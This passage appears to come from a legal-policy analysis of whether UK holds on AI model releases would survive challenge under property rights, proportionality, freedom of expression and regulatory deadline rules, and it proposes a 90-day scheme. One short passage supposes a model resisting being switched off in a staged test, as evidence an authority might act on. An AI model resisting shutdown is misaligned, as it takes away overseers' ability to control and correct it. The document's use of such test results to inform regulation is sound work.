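A 60-day hold on a model's release in the UK falls well short of depriving the developer of its property. The developer keeps the weights, can use the model in its own research and can sell access to it abroad. It might object that a six-month hold would outlast the model's lead over open competitors, so the model's most valuable months would be over before its UK release. That would be a serious loss, but the model could still earn money afterwards, and the tobacco and meat cases suggest that a court would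 treat the hold as a control of use.

A law that transferred the weights to the government for its own use would be much closer to deprivation. An order to delete the weights is harder to classify. In *AGOSI v UK* (1986), customs officers seized gold coins that smugglers had not finished paying for, and the innocent seller lost them permanently. The European Court of Human Rights still treated this as a control of use, because the forfeiture enforced a general ban on importing the coins.

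The classification matters because the state must normally pay compensation for a deprivation, and can refuse only in exceptional circumstances. The Court of Appeal described compensation for a control of use as rare. Whether it is due depends on whether the measure would strike a fair balance without it. The judges cited *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016) as an exception, in which severe limits on a salmon fisherman's catch did require compensation. A developer with an unusually heavy loss could rely on that case, but it could not assume that an expensive hold was enough to entitle it to compensation.

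### Foreign companies and losses abroad

A1P1 protects every "natural or legal person", which includes companies from outside the UK and Europe. Anheuser-Busch was American, Air Canada brought a case against the UK over the seizure of an aircraft, and foreign companies were among the claimants in the tobacco litigation. An American or Chinese AI developer could therefore claim, but a department of a foreign government could not, because the Convention does not let governmental bodies bring claims of this kind.

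The claim must come from the company whose possessions the hold affects. In *Agrotexim v Greece* (1995), shareholders in a brewery complained that the city of Athens had blocked the development of the brewery's land. The Strasbourg court held that they had no standing, because the land belonged to the company. Similarly, an AI developer's investors normally could not claim for a fall in the share price. In an AI group, the American parent may own the weights while a British or Irish subsidiary signs the contracts, so each might have to bring its own claim.

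British customers might have claims too. The claimants in *Breyer* included installers and equipment suppliers as well as the businesses that received the subsidy. A software company with a signed contract for access to a new model has an enforceable right, and a hold could stop it from supplying hospitals or banks that had already bought its product.

It is less clear whether A1P1 covers sales lost outside the UK. The Convention requires each state to protect people within its jurisdiction, which usually means its territory. If an order covered only British sales, but the company postponed its launch everywhere to avoid running two versions, the government would say that the company's own decision caused the foreign losses. The government lost with a similar argument in *Breyer*, where it blamed the companies for abandoning their projects, but the judges there assumed that it had intended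 them to do so. A developer would therefore have a stronger claim for its foreign losses if officials had used a British order to delay the release worldwide.

An order that expressly applied worldwide would be harder to defend on this point. If the authority forbade London-based Google DeepMind to launch a model in any country, the government could hardly argue that the resulting losses were unconnected to Britain. The same reasoning might help an American developer if the authority ordered it not to publish its weights on any website that British users could reach, because claiming the power to bind the company abroad would weaken the government's argument that it was not responsible for the company's rights there.

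In either case the developer would need evidence that separated its British loss from any other losses. One expert for the tobacco companies relied on takeovers in the United States and Turkey, which the High Court thought were almost no guide to the value of British trade marks. Another estimated that Philip Morris would lose between £340 million and £515 million, but did not exclude losses from EU packaging rules that took effect at the same time. If the US government had also put a model on hold, its developer would have to show how much extra the British order had cost.

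### The launch in ten days, with and without British contracts

Suppose a standstill power is already in force and the authority orders the US company to delay its British launch for 60 days. The company has a British subsidiary that sells its existing models.

| | With signed UK contracts for the new model | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | The contracts and the weights | The weights, and perhaps goodwill from earlier models |
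| Interference | Clear, because the subsidiary cannot supply the model on the agreed date | Arguable, because most of the loss is income the company only hoped to earn |
| Type | Control of use | Control of use |
| Claimant | The subsidiary for the contracts, the parent for the weights | The parent for the weights, the subsidiary for any goodwill |

The contracts would very probably be enough for the company to make the government justify the order. The government might point out that the subsidiary signed them knowing that Parliament had created the power. A judge could then give the loss less weight, but the contracts would still be possessions.

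Without contracts, the government would rely on *Ian Edgar* and *Malik* to argue that the company had lost only future profits. The company would answer that it owns the weights and that the order stops it from using them in the most valuable way, just as the packaging rules stopped tobacco companies from using their logos. That answer is probably good enough, because the court found a control of use in the tobacco case without requiring the companies to show a lost contract. It is less certain for weights, though, because they are a much newer kind of asset than trade marks. A judge who doubted that the weights were a possession might still consider whether the order was justified, in case a higher court disagreed.

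Under pre-clearance, the company's lawyers would know that it could not supply the model without approval, and would probably make its British contracts conditional on that approval. A delay would then postpone the start of those contracts without stopping the subsidiary from doing anything it had promised. The company would therefore have to rely mainly on its weights and existing goodwill, as it would if it had signed no contracts.

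## Whether a hold would be proportionate when the risk is uncertain

Even if a developer proved that a hold interfered with its property, the government could still defend the hold by showing that it had a legal basis, served the general interest and was proportionate. With a clear statute in force, most of the argument would be about proportionality. That argument would be difficult because the authority would have acted before anyone knew how much harm the model could do.

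### The four questions and the Bank Mellat case

British courts take their proportionality test from a case about an Iranian bank. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury ordered every firm in the UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Reed, one of the Supreme Court judges who heard the bank's challenge, set out four questions, which Singh (2025), in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, quotes in full. In plainer words, they are:

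1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure's likely contribution to the aim outweigh the harm to the people it affects?

A measure that fails on any of these is unlawful. Lord Reed would have upheld the Treasury's order, but Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* notes that his account of the test reflects the majority view.

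In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the bank by five votes to four. The majority accepted that a bank might unknowingly help a weapons programme, but found that any comparable bank posed the same risk and that the Treasury had not justified singling out this one. The reasons the Treasury gave in court also differed from those ministers had given Parliament. The four dissenting judges thought that the Treasury had good grounds for leaving other Iranian banks alone and deserved more latitude.

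An AI authority could easily repeat the Treasury's mistake. When the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic found that several less capable models could detect the same software vulnerabilities. If a British authority held one model because of a capability shared by competing models still on sale, the developer could argue that the order was arbitrary. The authority would need to show what the new model could do that the others could not.

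Bank Mellat also won on a separate ground, by six votes to three, because the Treasury had given it no notice and no chance to respond. The majority held that fairness requires both when an order targets a particular person, unless the statute rules them out or they would be impractical or defeat the order's purpose. A right to go to court afterwards was not enough, since the order took effect at once and could last 28 days before Parliament voted on it.

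Giving notice of an order is riskier with an AI model, because the developer could publish the weights before the order takes effect. Parliament could address this by making the launch unlawful as soon as the authority sends a draft order, and giving the developer a few days to respond before the authority confirms the order. The US company with a launch in ten days could then see AISI's results and respond to them before its planned launch date.

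### How much latitude judges allow

How strictly courts apply the four questions depends on the subject. In *AXA v Lord Advocate* (2011), insurers challenged an Act of the Scottish Parliament that let people claim damages for pleural plaques, symptomless scars on the lungs caused by asbestos. The Act reversed a ruling by the House of Lords and exposed the insurers to large claims on old policies. The Supreme Court applied a test that few laws fail, asking whether the Parliament's judgment on a matter of social policy was "manifestly without reasonable foundation", and upheld the Act.

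*R (SC) v Work and Pensions Secretary* (2021), an unsuccessful challenge to the two-child limit on child tax credit, made the approach more flexible. Singh explains that judges now ask how wide a margin of judgement suits the circumstances, rather than whether a case belongs in the "manifestly without reasonable foundation" category. The margin is wide for economic and social policy, national security and sensitive moral questions, where the result may be the same as under the old formula.

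The leading recent authority is *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), in which the UK Supreme Court decided two challenges to sanctions that Britain imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2022, ministers froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, worldwide and detained the *Phi*, a yacht that belonged to a Russian owner's company, Dalston Projects. The court upheld the yacht's detention unanimously and the asset freeze by four to one.

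The majority said that a court must decide for itself whether a measure is proportionate, not merely whether the minister was rational. But it gave ministers wide latitude because they are responsible for foreign policy and know more about it. When the public interest is very important, a looser connection between the measure and its aim can be enough. Ministers had to show only that freezing one man's assets could plausibly contribute to the combined effect of all the sanctions, not that it would change Russian policy. REDRESS (2025) records that nobody had put forward a viable, less intrusive alternative.

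Lord Leggatt, who dissented on the asset freeze, thought the government had shown no rational connection between Shvidler's money and the war. He also objected to deferring to ministers on whether they had struck a fair balance. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) quotes his view that courts fail in their duty if they "simply rubber-stamp assertions made by the executive". It calls this partly unfair to the majority, which did make its own assessment, but also criticises the majority for describing ministers' latitude in terms that suggest judges may not review decisions within it.

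The majority's approach would help a British government defend a hold based on the risk of cyber attacks, which are plainly a matter of national security. It would help less with a hold based on the risk of unreliable medical advice. Judges also have less reason to defer on facts that can be tested. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a replica of a hospital's network, but no experiment can show whether freezing a bank account influences the Kremlin. A judge can ask for the test results and compare them with the developer's. The authority's estimate of how many criminals would use that ability is closer to the predictions in *Shvidler*, and judges would probably give it more weight.

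A court's deference should also depend on whose judgement the decision rests on. If a minister followed AISI's recommendation, the court would have good reason to respect the technical judgement behind it. If a minister held a model that AISI had cleared, the government could not rely on AISI's expertise and would need another explanation for the hold.

### LetterOne's forced sale of Upp

The closest British precedent for a challenge to a hold comes from the National Security and Investment Act. In January 2021 LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian billionaires, paid £100 for a broadband company that had not yet started operating. It renamed the company Upp and invested £143.7 million in building a fibre network in the east of England. Before the purchase, a senior official had said that she "could not imagine" ministers calling the deal in for review. They did so in May 2022,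 and in December they ordered LetterOne to sell Upp because they feared that Russia could put pressure on the founders and use the company to collect customers' data or disrupt the network.

LetterOne accepted there was a risk but said lesser measures would deal with it. Under a package that officials had drawn up, based partly on LetterOne's proposals, Upp would have set up a security committee, paid for an outside auditor and kept sensitive data and sites away from LetterOne's representatives. The National Cyber Security Centre advised that this was not enough, because the government would have had to trust those arrangements for as long as the network lasted, possibly three decades.

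In *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, the High Court judge, Farbey (2024), held that the order was proportionate and that ministers did not have to wait for Russia to act before preventing the harm. She had to assess the fair balance for herself, but she reasoned that because judges are poorly placed to predict future threats, the difference between doing that and checking whether the minister's decision was rational was "in practice small". She also found that LetterOne's submissions undermined its case, because it had insisted on keeping some influence over Upp's board.

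LetterOne's complaint about procedure failed too. The company had received a summary of the risks and made written representations three times. Farbey held that this was fair, and that ministers did not have to send LetterOne their provisional findings first, although the CMA does so in merger cases. Part of the evidence was secret, so special advocates represented LetterOne's interests in hearings that its own lawyers could not attend.

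LetterOne appealed only on compensation, arguing that buyers had offered less because they knew it had to sell, and that the government should make up the difference. The Court of Appeal disagreed in November 2025. Singh pointed out that LetterOne had chosen its buyer and kept the proceeds, and that the Act allows ministers to give financial help but doesn't require it. According to the UK Supreme Court's *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, the judges gave permission for a further appeal in March 2026 and heard it on 10 November. They must decide whether the state may deprive someone of property without ensuring that the owner gets its market value, if paying would not undermine the policy. Law360's *LetterOne Says UK Must Compensate It For Forced Sale* reports LetterOne's argument that the government acted unlawfully by depriving it of property in this way.

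A ruling for LetterOne would not necessarily help an AI developer, because a temporary loss of sales is probably a control of use. The High Court's reasoning on lesser measures matters more. It favours the government, but the factual differences help developers. Officials rejected the alternative for Upp partly because it was untested and would have to work for decades. AISI could test an AI company's proposed safeguard in days, and the safeguard would have to work only until the next review.

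### Evidence when scientists disagree

The precautionary principle allows a public body to act against a serious risk before scientists have proved it. British courts have no single rule on how much evidence this requires. The UK Human Rights Blog reports that in *Bank Mellat*, Lord Sumption said the consequences of nuclear proliferation were serious enough to justify "a precautionary approach". He still found the Treasury's order unlawful, after what he called "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence" (quoted in the blog's *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013). A grave danger therefore lets the government act with less certainty, but it does not justify a measure that makes little sense on the known facts.

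The fullest judicial account of this question comes from an EU case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because bacteria that became resistant to it might spread to people. Pfizer was the only producer. The EU's own expert committee had found no immediate risk to public health, and scientists disagreed about whether resistance passed from animals to humans in this way.

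The court upheld the ban. It held that an authority can act before the harm is proved or has happened, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The available scientific data must adequately support the existence of the risk, and experts must assess those data as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. Politicians may then decide how much risk is acceptable. They may reject their experts' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. British courts no longer have to follow general principles of EU law, but they could still find this reasoning persuasive.

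In *Dolan v Health Secretary* (2020), Simon Dolan and others challenged the first Covid lockdown in England. The Court of Appeal held that the minister had the power to impose the rules. It refused to let the other arguments go further, partly because the government had already repealed the rules. It described the balance between public health and other interests as a matter of political judgement. Ministers knew little about the virus in March 2020, but people were already dying of it. The rules also required ministers to review the restrictions at least every 21 days and end any they no longer thought necessary.

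A prediction that larger AI models will eventually become dangerous would probably count as hypothetical if it were the only evidence. Suppose instead that AISI gives the US company's model 20 attempts to break into a realistic replica network and it succeeds six times, while the best model already on sale fails all 20. If the two models were equally capable, there would be only about a 1% chance that all six successes would come from the new one. The company could still argue that the replica had weaker defences than a real hospital. But the authority would have relevant data and a reason for concern, which should be enough for a short hold.

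Evidence about loss of control would be harder to assess. A model might resist being switched off in a staged test, and experts might disagree about whether it would do the same in real use. Under the *Pfizer* approach, the authority could act on that result if its testers explained why they thought the behaviour might carry over and addressed the company's reasons for thinking it would not. The authority would also have to consider the risk of holding the model, since delaying one that finds software vulnerabilities leaves some of them unrepaired.

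### The fisherman who won

A restriction can have good scientific support and still place too much of the burden on one person. Nigel Mott made his living from a lease to fish for salmon in the Severn estuary, and had been catching about 600 a year. To protect salmon in the River Wye, the Environment Agency limited him to 30 in 2012 and to fewer in the next two years, without compensation.

In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the agency's limit on Mott's salmon catch breached A1P1. It accepted that the agency could protect the salmon, but the limit had removed at least 95% of the benefit of his fishing right. Most of the cost of the policy had fallen on him, and the agency had not considered the effect on his livelihood. The court stressed that the facts were exceptional.

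LetterOne, by contrast, was a large investor that could put its money elsewhere. A court would probably treat Google or OpenAI like LetterOne if a hold delayed one of their many products. A start-up with a single model and enough cash for three months would be closer to Mott's position. The authority could reduce the risk of losing such a case by asking how the hold would affect the company, recording the company's answer and considering whether limited sales to vetted customers would keep it in business.

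### Challenging the Act or challenging one decision

A developer could object to the law itself or to the way the authority had used it. The second objection is much more likely to succeed under a standstill power, because the authority can choose when to make an order and what to put in it, so the Act can operate without breaching anyone's rights. LetterOne asked for a declaration that part of the 2021 Act was incompatible with the Convention, but did not pursue the point at the hearing. Farbey J therefore assumed that the scheme was compatible if ministers operated it lawfully.

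If the Act itself required a six-month delay for every covered model, the authority would make no decision that a court could review. The developer would have to challenge the Act, and even a declaration of incompatibility would leave the delay in force. The Scottish Act in the *AXA* case was more vulnerable, because courts can strike down Acts of the devolved parliaments that breach Convention rights. Courts can also normally quash regulations made by ministers, so a developer might have more success against a badly drawn list of covered models if ministers had set it in regulations.

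Parliament may also make general rules that catch some harmless cases. In *Animal Defenders International v UK* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted, by nine votes to eight, Britain's complete ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The court said that the stronger the general case for a rule, the less weight it would give to the rule's effect on a particular claimant. Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban carefully, which also influenced the court. Ministers who wanted a general delay for AI models would therefore help their case by publishing the evidence for it and explaining why they had rejected narrower options.

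In either kind of challenge, an appeal court would probably reassess proportionality in full for the first developer to sue. The *Shvidler* judges said that appeal courts should do this when a case raises new questions of principle or is very important to society. Singh did so in LetterOne's case because it was the first under the 2021 Act to reach the Court of Appeal.

### Three holds compared

The answers to the four questions differ between a brief hold based on evidence, a long hold on every model and a hold with no end date.

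| | 30 days after a specific test result | Six months for every covered model | Indefinite hold renewed without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rational connection | Yes, if the model adds to what attackers already have | Strong for dangerous models, weak for modest updates | Weaker as attackers get the model elsewhere |
| Less intrusive measure | Perhaps a version without the dangerous tools | A short screen, with longer holds for the few models that fail it | New tests, or release with conditions |
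| Fair balance | Probably | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Deciding fact | Whether the safeguards withstand AISI's tests | How many dangerous models a short screen would miss | Whether the model is already on sale abroad |

The 30-day hold would be the easiest to defend. It would be most open to challenge if the company could instead release a restricted version of the model, such as one that cannot run code. If AISI has already tried and failed to make that version dangerous, a court would probably find that a narrower order would have been enough. If AISI has not yet tested the version, or has bypassed its restrictions, the full hold should survive. The company should therefore propose a specific alternative before the order takes effect and give AISI the means to test it.

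In the earlier example, with 38 harmless models a year, a six-month hold on every covered model would delay harmless releases by a total of about 6,900 days, compared with 832 under the 15-day waiting period. Developers would argue that the waiting period is a less intrusive measure. The government could reply that the waiting period would not protect the public equally well, and the strength of that reply would depend on how many dangerous models the quick screen missed in trials. A court would give Parliament considerable latitude on this, so the developers might well lose, even though a six-month delay could outlast a harmless model's lead over its competitors.

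The judges in *Shvidler* accepted an asset freeze with no end date because sanctions often have to be open-ended to put pressure on people. A hold has a different purpose, which is to give an authority time to investigate, and that reason disappears if nobody is investigating. A hold can still be justified when the investigation finds nothing new. If AISI repeats its tests after three months and gets the same result, the danger remains and so does the case for the hold. But the authority cannot show that the hold is still necessary if nobody has repeated the tests. Even the EU's ban on virginiamycin required officials to re-examine it within two years.

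Release abroad would make renewing the hold harder to justify. Suppose that if every attacker could use the model, the monthly chance of an attack costing British organisations £2 billion would rise by five percentage points. The expected cost would be £100 million a month. If a UK-only hold keeps the model from only one attacker in ten, it prevents roughly £10 million of that, while costing the company £20 million a month in British revenue. Judges would ask what the hold was still achieving, but they would not decide the case by this calculation. Lord Leggatt specifically rejected the idea that rights and public benefits share a common measure.

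The same objection applies from the first day if the company immediately launches the model abroad. A 30-day order is easier to defend against it, because hospitals and energy companies can use the month to repair their systems while ministers try to persuade the company or the US government to delay the launch elsewhere. Both reasons would be weak after a year.

### Open weights and freedom of expression

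A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights might also rely on Article 10 of the Convention, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. The state can limit this freedom for reasons including national security, public safety and preventing crime, but it must show that the limit is "necessary in a democratic society". This requirement would give the developer a stronger argument than property rights alone.

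It is unsettled whether model weights are expression. One argument that they are is that researchers publish weights to share knowledge, and others learn by studying and changing the model. American courts have treated computer source code as speech, for instance in *Junger v Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software. The European Court of Human Rights has also read Article 10 broadly. In *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v Sweden* (2013), it held that the founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, were exercising their freedom of expression even though users shared copyrighted films and music without permission. The court still found the founders' convictions justified.

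However, a person cannot read any idea in a file of a trillion numbers, and the authority would be concerned about what the model does when someone runs it. A British court might well accept that publication falls within Article 10 but give it less protection than a newspaper article. The Pirate Bay judgment suggests this, because the European Court of Human Rights gave Sweden a wide margin on material that was not political speech. A company selling access through an API would have a weaker claim than one publishing weights, since it mainly supplies a service. A research paper about the model would have a much stronger claim, so a hold should leave the developer free to publish its findings and criticise the order.

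If Article 10 did apply, a hold would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. The Convention allows these, but the Strasbourg court examines them with particular care. *Observer and Guardian v UK* (1991) concerned injunctions that stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former MI5 officer. The court warned that even a short delay can deprive news of its value. It accepted the injunctions until July 1987, when an American publisher released the book, but found that keeping them in place after that breached Article 10 because the information was no longer secret. A British ban on publishing weights would face the same difficulty once the weights were available on foreign websites.

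The scope of the order would also matter. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court trying to block one website blocked every site hosted on Google Sites, including an academic's. The Strasbourg court found a breach because Turkish law did not control the scope of such bans tightly enough. A British authority that wanted to remove a dangerous model from Hugging Face should therefore order the removal of particular files rather than block the whole platform.

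Article 10 would also affect emergency injunctions. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act, a judge can stop a publication before trial only if satisfied that the applicant is likely to win. In *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), the House of Lords said that "likely" normally means more likely than not, but that a lower probability can be enough when the consequences of publication would be especially grave. An authority seeking to stop the release of weights that could help someone make a biological weapon could rely on that exception.

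## How long a hold could last

A 30-day hold would be much easier to defend in court than a six-month one. But a statute with a 30-day limit can still keep a product off the market for six months, because officials often start counting only after they have accepted the company's paperwork, and they may stop counting while they wait for answers.

### Time limits now in force

The table shows the rules as they stood in December 2026. The merger limits come from the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the investment limits from the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the medicines limits from the MHRA's *National assessment procedure for medicines*, and the financial limits from the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*.

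| Review | Clock starts when | Basic period | Extension | Clock-stop | If the authority misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger, phase 1 | The CMA confirms that it has enough information | 40 working days | None for the main decision | A company fails to answer a formal information request on time | The CMA can no longer open phase 2 |
| Merger, phase 2 | The CMA refers the merger for in-depth investigation | 24 weeks | 8 weeks (11 in a fast-track case), plus any period the companies agree to | As in phase 1 | The case ends and the deal can go ahead |
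| National security screening | Officials accept the notification | 30 working days | None | None | A deal that needs approval still lacks it |
| National security assessment | The minister calls in the deal | 30 working days | 45 working days, plus any period the buyer agrees to | An information request is outstanding | A deal that needs approval still lacks it |
| New medicine | The MHRA has checked that the application is complete | 210 days | None | The company is answering questions | The medicine stays unlicensed |
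| FCA authorisation | The FCA receives the application | 6 months if complete, 12 if not | None | None | The firm stays unauthorised |
| FCA change in control | The FCA acknowledges a complete notification | 60 working days | None | Once, for up to 20 working days, or 30 for some foreign or unregulated buyers | The purchase counts as approved |

Merger control can take the longest. After an adverse phase 2 report, the *Enterprise Act 2002* gives the CMA another 12 weeks to put remedies in place, which the CMA can extend by six weeks for special reasons. A merger review that used every week of both phases and the remedies stage would take about 58 weeks, not counting any agreed extensions.

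Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT response to financial services growth and competitiveness strategy cross cutting reforms* (2026) reports that on 12 May the Treasury confirmed plans to legislate for shorter financial deadlines. The limits for new firms would fall from six months to four for a complete application and from 12 months to ten for an incomplete one. Cooley's *UK Government Confirms Cross-Cutting Reforms to Financial Services Regulatory Framework* adds that the limit for approving senior managers would fall from three months to two. Ministers would also be able to change the deadlines later through secondary legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *HM Treasury response to regulatory cross-cutting reforms consultation*. An AI law would need that flexibility too, because nobody yet knows how long a good evaluation of next year's models will take.

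The merger proposals would add a little time. The Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom* reports that in May ministers confirmed a plan to give the CMA 20 working days instead of ten to consider remedies at the end of phase 1. Companies would still have to make an offer by the fifth day, but HSF Kramer's *Consultation on proposals to improve merger regime* says the CMA could allow them five more days to improve it. Another proposal would exclude the Christmas holidays from the timetable, as Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* notes. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could file on 23 December and use up part of the review while the testers were away.

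### How companies and officials stretch a deadline

An authority can gain time most easily by disputing whether a notification is complete. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a minister can reject a notification that lacks enough information to decide whether to call in the acquisition for review. The minister must give written reasons, but what counts as enough is a matter of judgement. The median wait for acceptance of a mandatory notification rose from four working days in 2022–23 to 11 in 2025–26, according to Macfarlanes' *More screenings, but fewer interventions*.

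In merger cases, most of this early work happens during "pre-notification", when the companies and the CMA discuss a draft filing. In 2025 the CMA set a target of finishing this stage within 40 working days in most cases. Phase 1 can then take another 40 working days, so the two stages together last 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, if both take the full time. The target no longer applies if the companies ask to opt out or repeatedly answer questions late.

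Companies can also start the clock by filing very little, hoping that the deadline arrives before officials notice what is missing. The FCA's rules deal with both problems quite well, since an incomplete application gets a longer deadline but still has one. An AI authority could have three working days to list what was missing from a file, after which the file would count as complete.

Information requests cause longer delays. A company seeking approval for an innovative medicine has up to six months to answer the MHRA's first questions and three months for each of up to two further rounds. If it used all that time, a 210-day review would take about 19 months. The company causes much of this delay, but the regulator decides how many questions to ask. Ministers reviewing acquisitions are asking for information more often, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26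 annual report published*. Each request during an assessment stops the clock, even if the buyer answers promptly.

The merger rule is fairer because the clock stops only if a company misses the deadline for a formal request. The change-in-control rule is stricter still, allowing the FCA only one pause, but it would suit AI less well because testers may find an unexpected ability during a review. If they had already used their pause, they could not get more time to investigate it.

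Extensions "by agreement" are often not fully voluntary, because a company that expects a refusal on the last day will usually agree to more time. The law sets no limit on the length or number of agreed extensions in phase 2 or in a national security assessment. The CMA says it will agree to them mainly to keep pace with foreign regulators or to consider an early offer of remedies. Parliament has capped agreed extensions to another deadline, the four months the CMA normally has to refer a completed merger for phase 2. Better Regulation's *Extension of time-limits* shows that the companies can agree to add no more than 20 working days.

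A company can also restart the review period by withdrawing its filing and submitting it again. American merger lawyers call this "pull and refile", and it can give officials another 30 days to review a deal without opening a full investigation. In Britain a company can withdraw a merger notice at any time, but if the CMA suspects that the deal will still go ahead, it can keep investigating without the original deadline. An AI authority could informally extend its review in the same way, by telling a developer that it will refuse the application unless the developer refiles. The law could prevent this by counting days for each model rather than each application, and by treating a renamed or slightly altered model as the same one.

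### A 30-day review that takes six months

Suppose an AI law copied the time limits in the 2021 Act and a developer notified the authority of a new model on Monday 11 January 2027. The calendar below leaves out weekends and English bank holidays.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Working days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer files its notification | – |
| 26 January | The authority accepts the file, which starts the 30-day review | 11 |
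| 8 March | The authority calls in the model on the last day of the review | 29 |
| 22 March | The authority asks for more test results, which stops the clock | 10 |
| 14 April | The clock restarts after the developer has answered | 15 |
| 13 May | The authority's first 30 days have run out and its 45-day extension begins | 20 |
| 15 July | The authority decides on the last day of the extension | 44 |

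The nominal 30 working days have become 130, or just over six months, counting the day of the decision, without any official missing a deadline or the developer agreeing to anything. By then, open models may have caught up with the one being held.

A hold of 130 working days would not be extreme. In Macfarlanes' figures for 2025–26, the median was 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification, 29 to clear the deal or call it in, and 90 from call-in to a final order. These also add up to 130, although the median for a whole case could differ. Called-in deals that ministers cleared took a median of 47 working days after the call-in, so a harmless model could still wait about four months in all.

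### Deemed approval and deemed refusal

A deadline has little force if nothing happens when the authority misses it. Deemed approval, which applies to changes in control of FCA-regulated firms, puts the risk of delay on the authority and the public. Similarly, under the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the CMA cannot open a phase 2 merger investigation once the phase 1 period has expired without a decision. Better Regulation's *Sections 77 and 78* shows that a phase 2 case also ends if the CMA has not published its report in time. The CMA can still act after some missed phase 1 deadlines, such as when a company gave it false information, and an AI law would need the same exception.

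Under the Provision of Services Regulations 2009, which cover many business licences but not financial services, an application is normally deemed approved if the authority does not decide in time. The authority must publish its time limit in advance and can extend it once if the case is complex enough. It can have a different rule only for an overriding reason of public interest, which can include public safety. A government that rejected deemed approval for dangerous AI models would therefore be following an exception these regulations already recognise.

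Deemed refusal makes the applicant bear the delay but gives it a way to get a decision. If an English council has not decided an ordinary planning application after eight weeks, the applicant can appeal as if the council had refused. The building work remains unlawful, but someone other than the council can now decide the case. A company waiting for a medicines licence or national security approval has neither an approval nor a refusal to challenge, so it may have to seek judicial review just to get a decision.

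The FCA almost always meets its change-in-control deadline, which supporters of deemed approval can cite. But an authority that is short of time may refuse an application to be safe. The FCA accepts that its new, faster authorisation targets reduce the risk of more refusals but don't remove it. An authority short of time may also approve something it should have examined for longer, and the American study of medicines approved close to a legal deadline gives some reason to worry about that.

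For AI, the best rule on missed deadlines depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. A missed deadline could reasonably count as approval for API access, but for open weights it should count as a refusal that the developer can urgently appeal to a tribunal.

### Automatic suspension in public procurement

In public procurement, a hold can start without an official or a judge ordering it. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a public body must usually wait eight working days between announcing the winner of a contract and signing it. If a losing bidder brings a claim and the public body learns of it within that time, the law automatically forbids the signing. The public body can ask the court to lift this suspension. The judge weighs the public interest, including the harm from delaying the service, against the interests of the bidders, and considers whether money would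 be an adequate remedy.

Under an AI law, a formal objection from AISI during the waiting period could suspend the launch in the same way, and the developer could ask a tribunal to lift the suspension. AISI would not have to prove its case within a few days, and an independent judge could quickly lift a suspension based on a weak objection.

Parliament should let only the authority start a suspension. In procurement, a losing bidder can start one, and it may benefit from the delay, particularly if it already holds the old contract. An AI company would benefit at least as much from delaying a competitor's launch. The suspension should also have an end date, whereas a procurement suspension can last until the court decides the whole claim.

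### Testing times and the gap between models

Outside testers usually have weeks to test a model before its release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and about four with GPT-5 that summer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's models were getting only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. AISI has said less about its own access, but it acknowledged that its time was limited when it tested OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart in 2024.

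Developers now release new models in quick succession. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026. That is six steps in the version number over 336 days, or one every eight weeks on average. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later, in February 2026. At that pace, a developer could have three newer versions ready by the end of the 185-day wait for a decision in the calendar above.

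A long hold would also become harder to justify as competing models appeared. If developers released 40 covered models a year, about ten others would come out during a 90-day hold. Some might have the same ability that worried the testers, which would expose the authority to the objection that succeeded in *Bank Mellat*.

### A 90-day limit

The British precedents are a better guide to the structure of a time limit than to its length. They suggest a short first look, a longer review only if officials find cause for concern, and a stricter test each time officials ask for more time. Merger law already includes a very short first look. According to The Legal 500, companies with "strategic market status", the CMA's label for the most powerful digital firms, must wait five working days after the CMA accepts their filing before completing certain deals. An AI authority would need longer to run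 tests, but 15 days should be enough for a quick screen if the developer files its own results with the notification.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is the best model for renewal because it requires stronger grounds for each extension. The minister can call in a deal on reasonable suspicion. To extend the review by 45 working days, the minister must reasonably believe that the risk exists or would arise, and that the assessment needs more time. Before agreeing a further voluntary period, the minister must be satisfied that the risk is more likely than not.

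An AI law could use the same 30 and 45, but in calendar days:

| Stage | Length | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 15 days | Nothing |
| First hold | 30 days | Reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm |
| One renewal | 45 days | A reasonable belief, based on tests during the hold, that the release would create a serious risk, and a list of the tests still to run |
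| Final decision | By day 90 | That serious harm is more likely than not if the release goes ahead, or a lower probability if the harm would be catastrophic |

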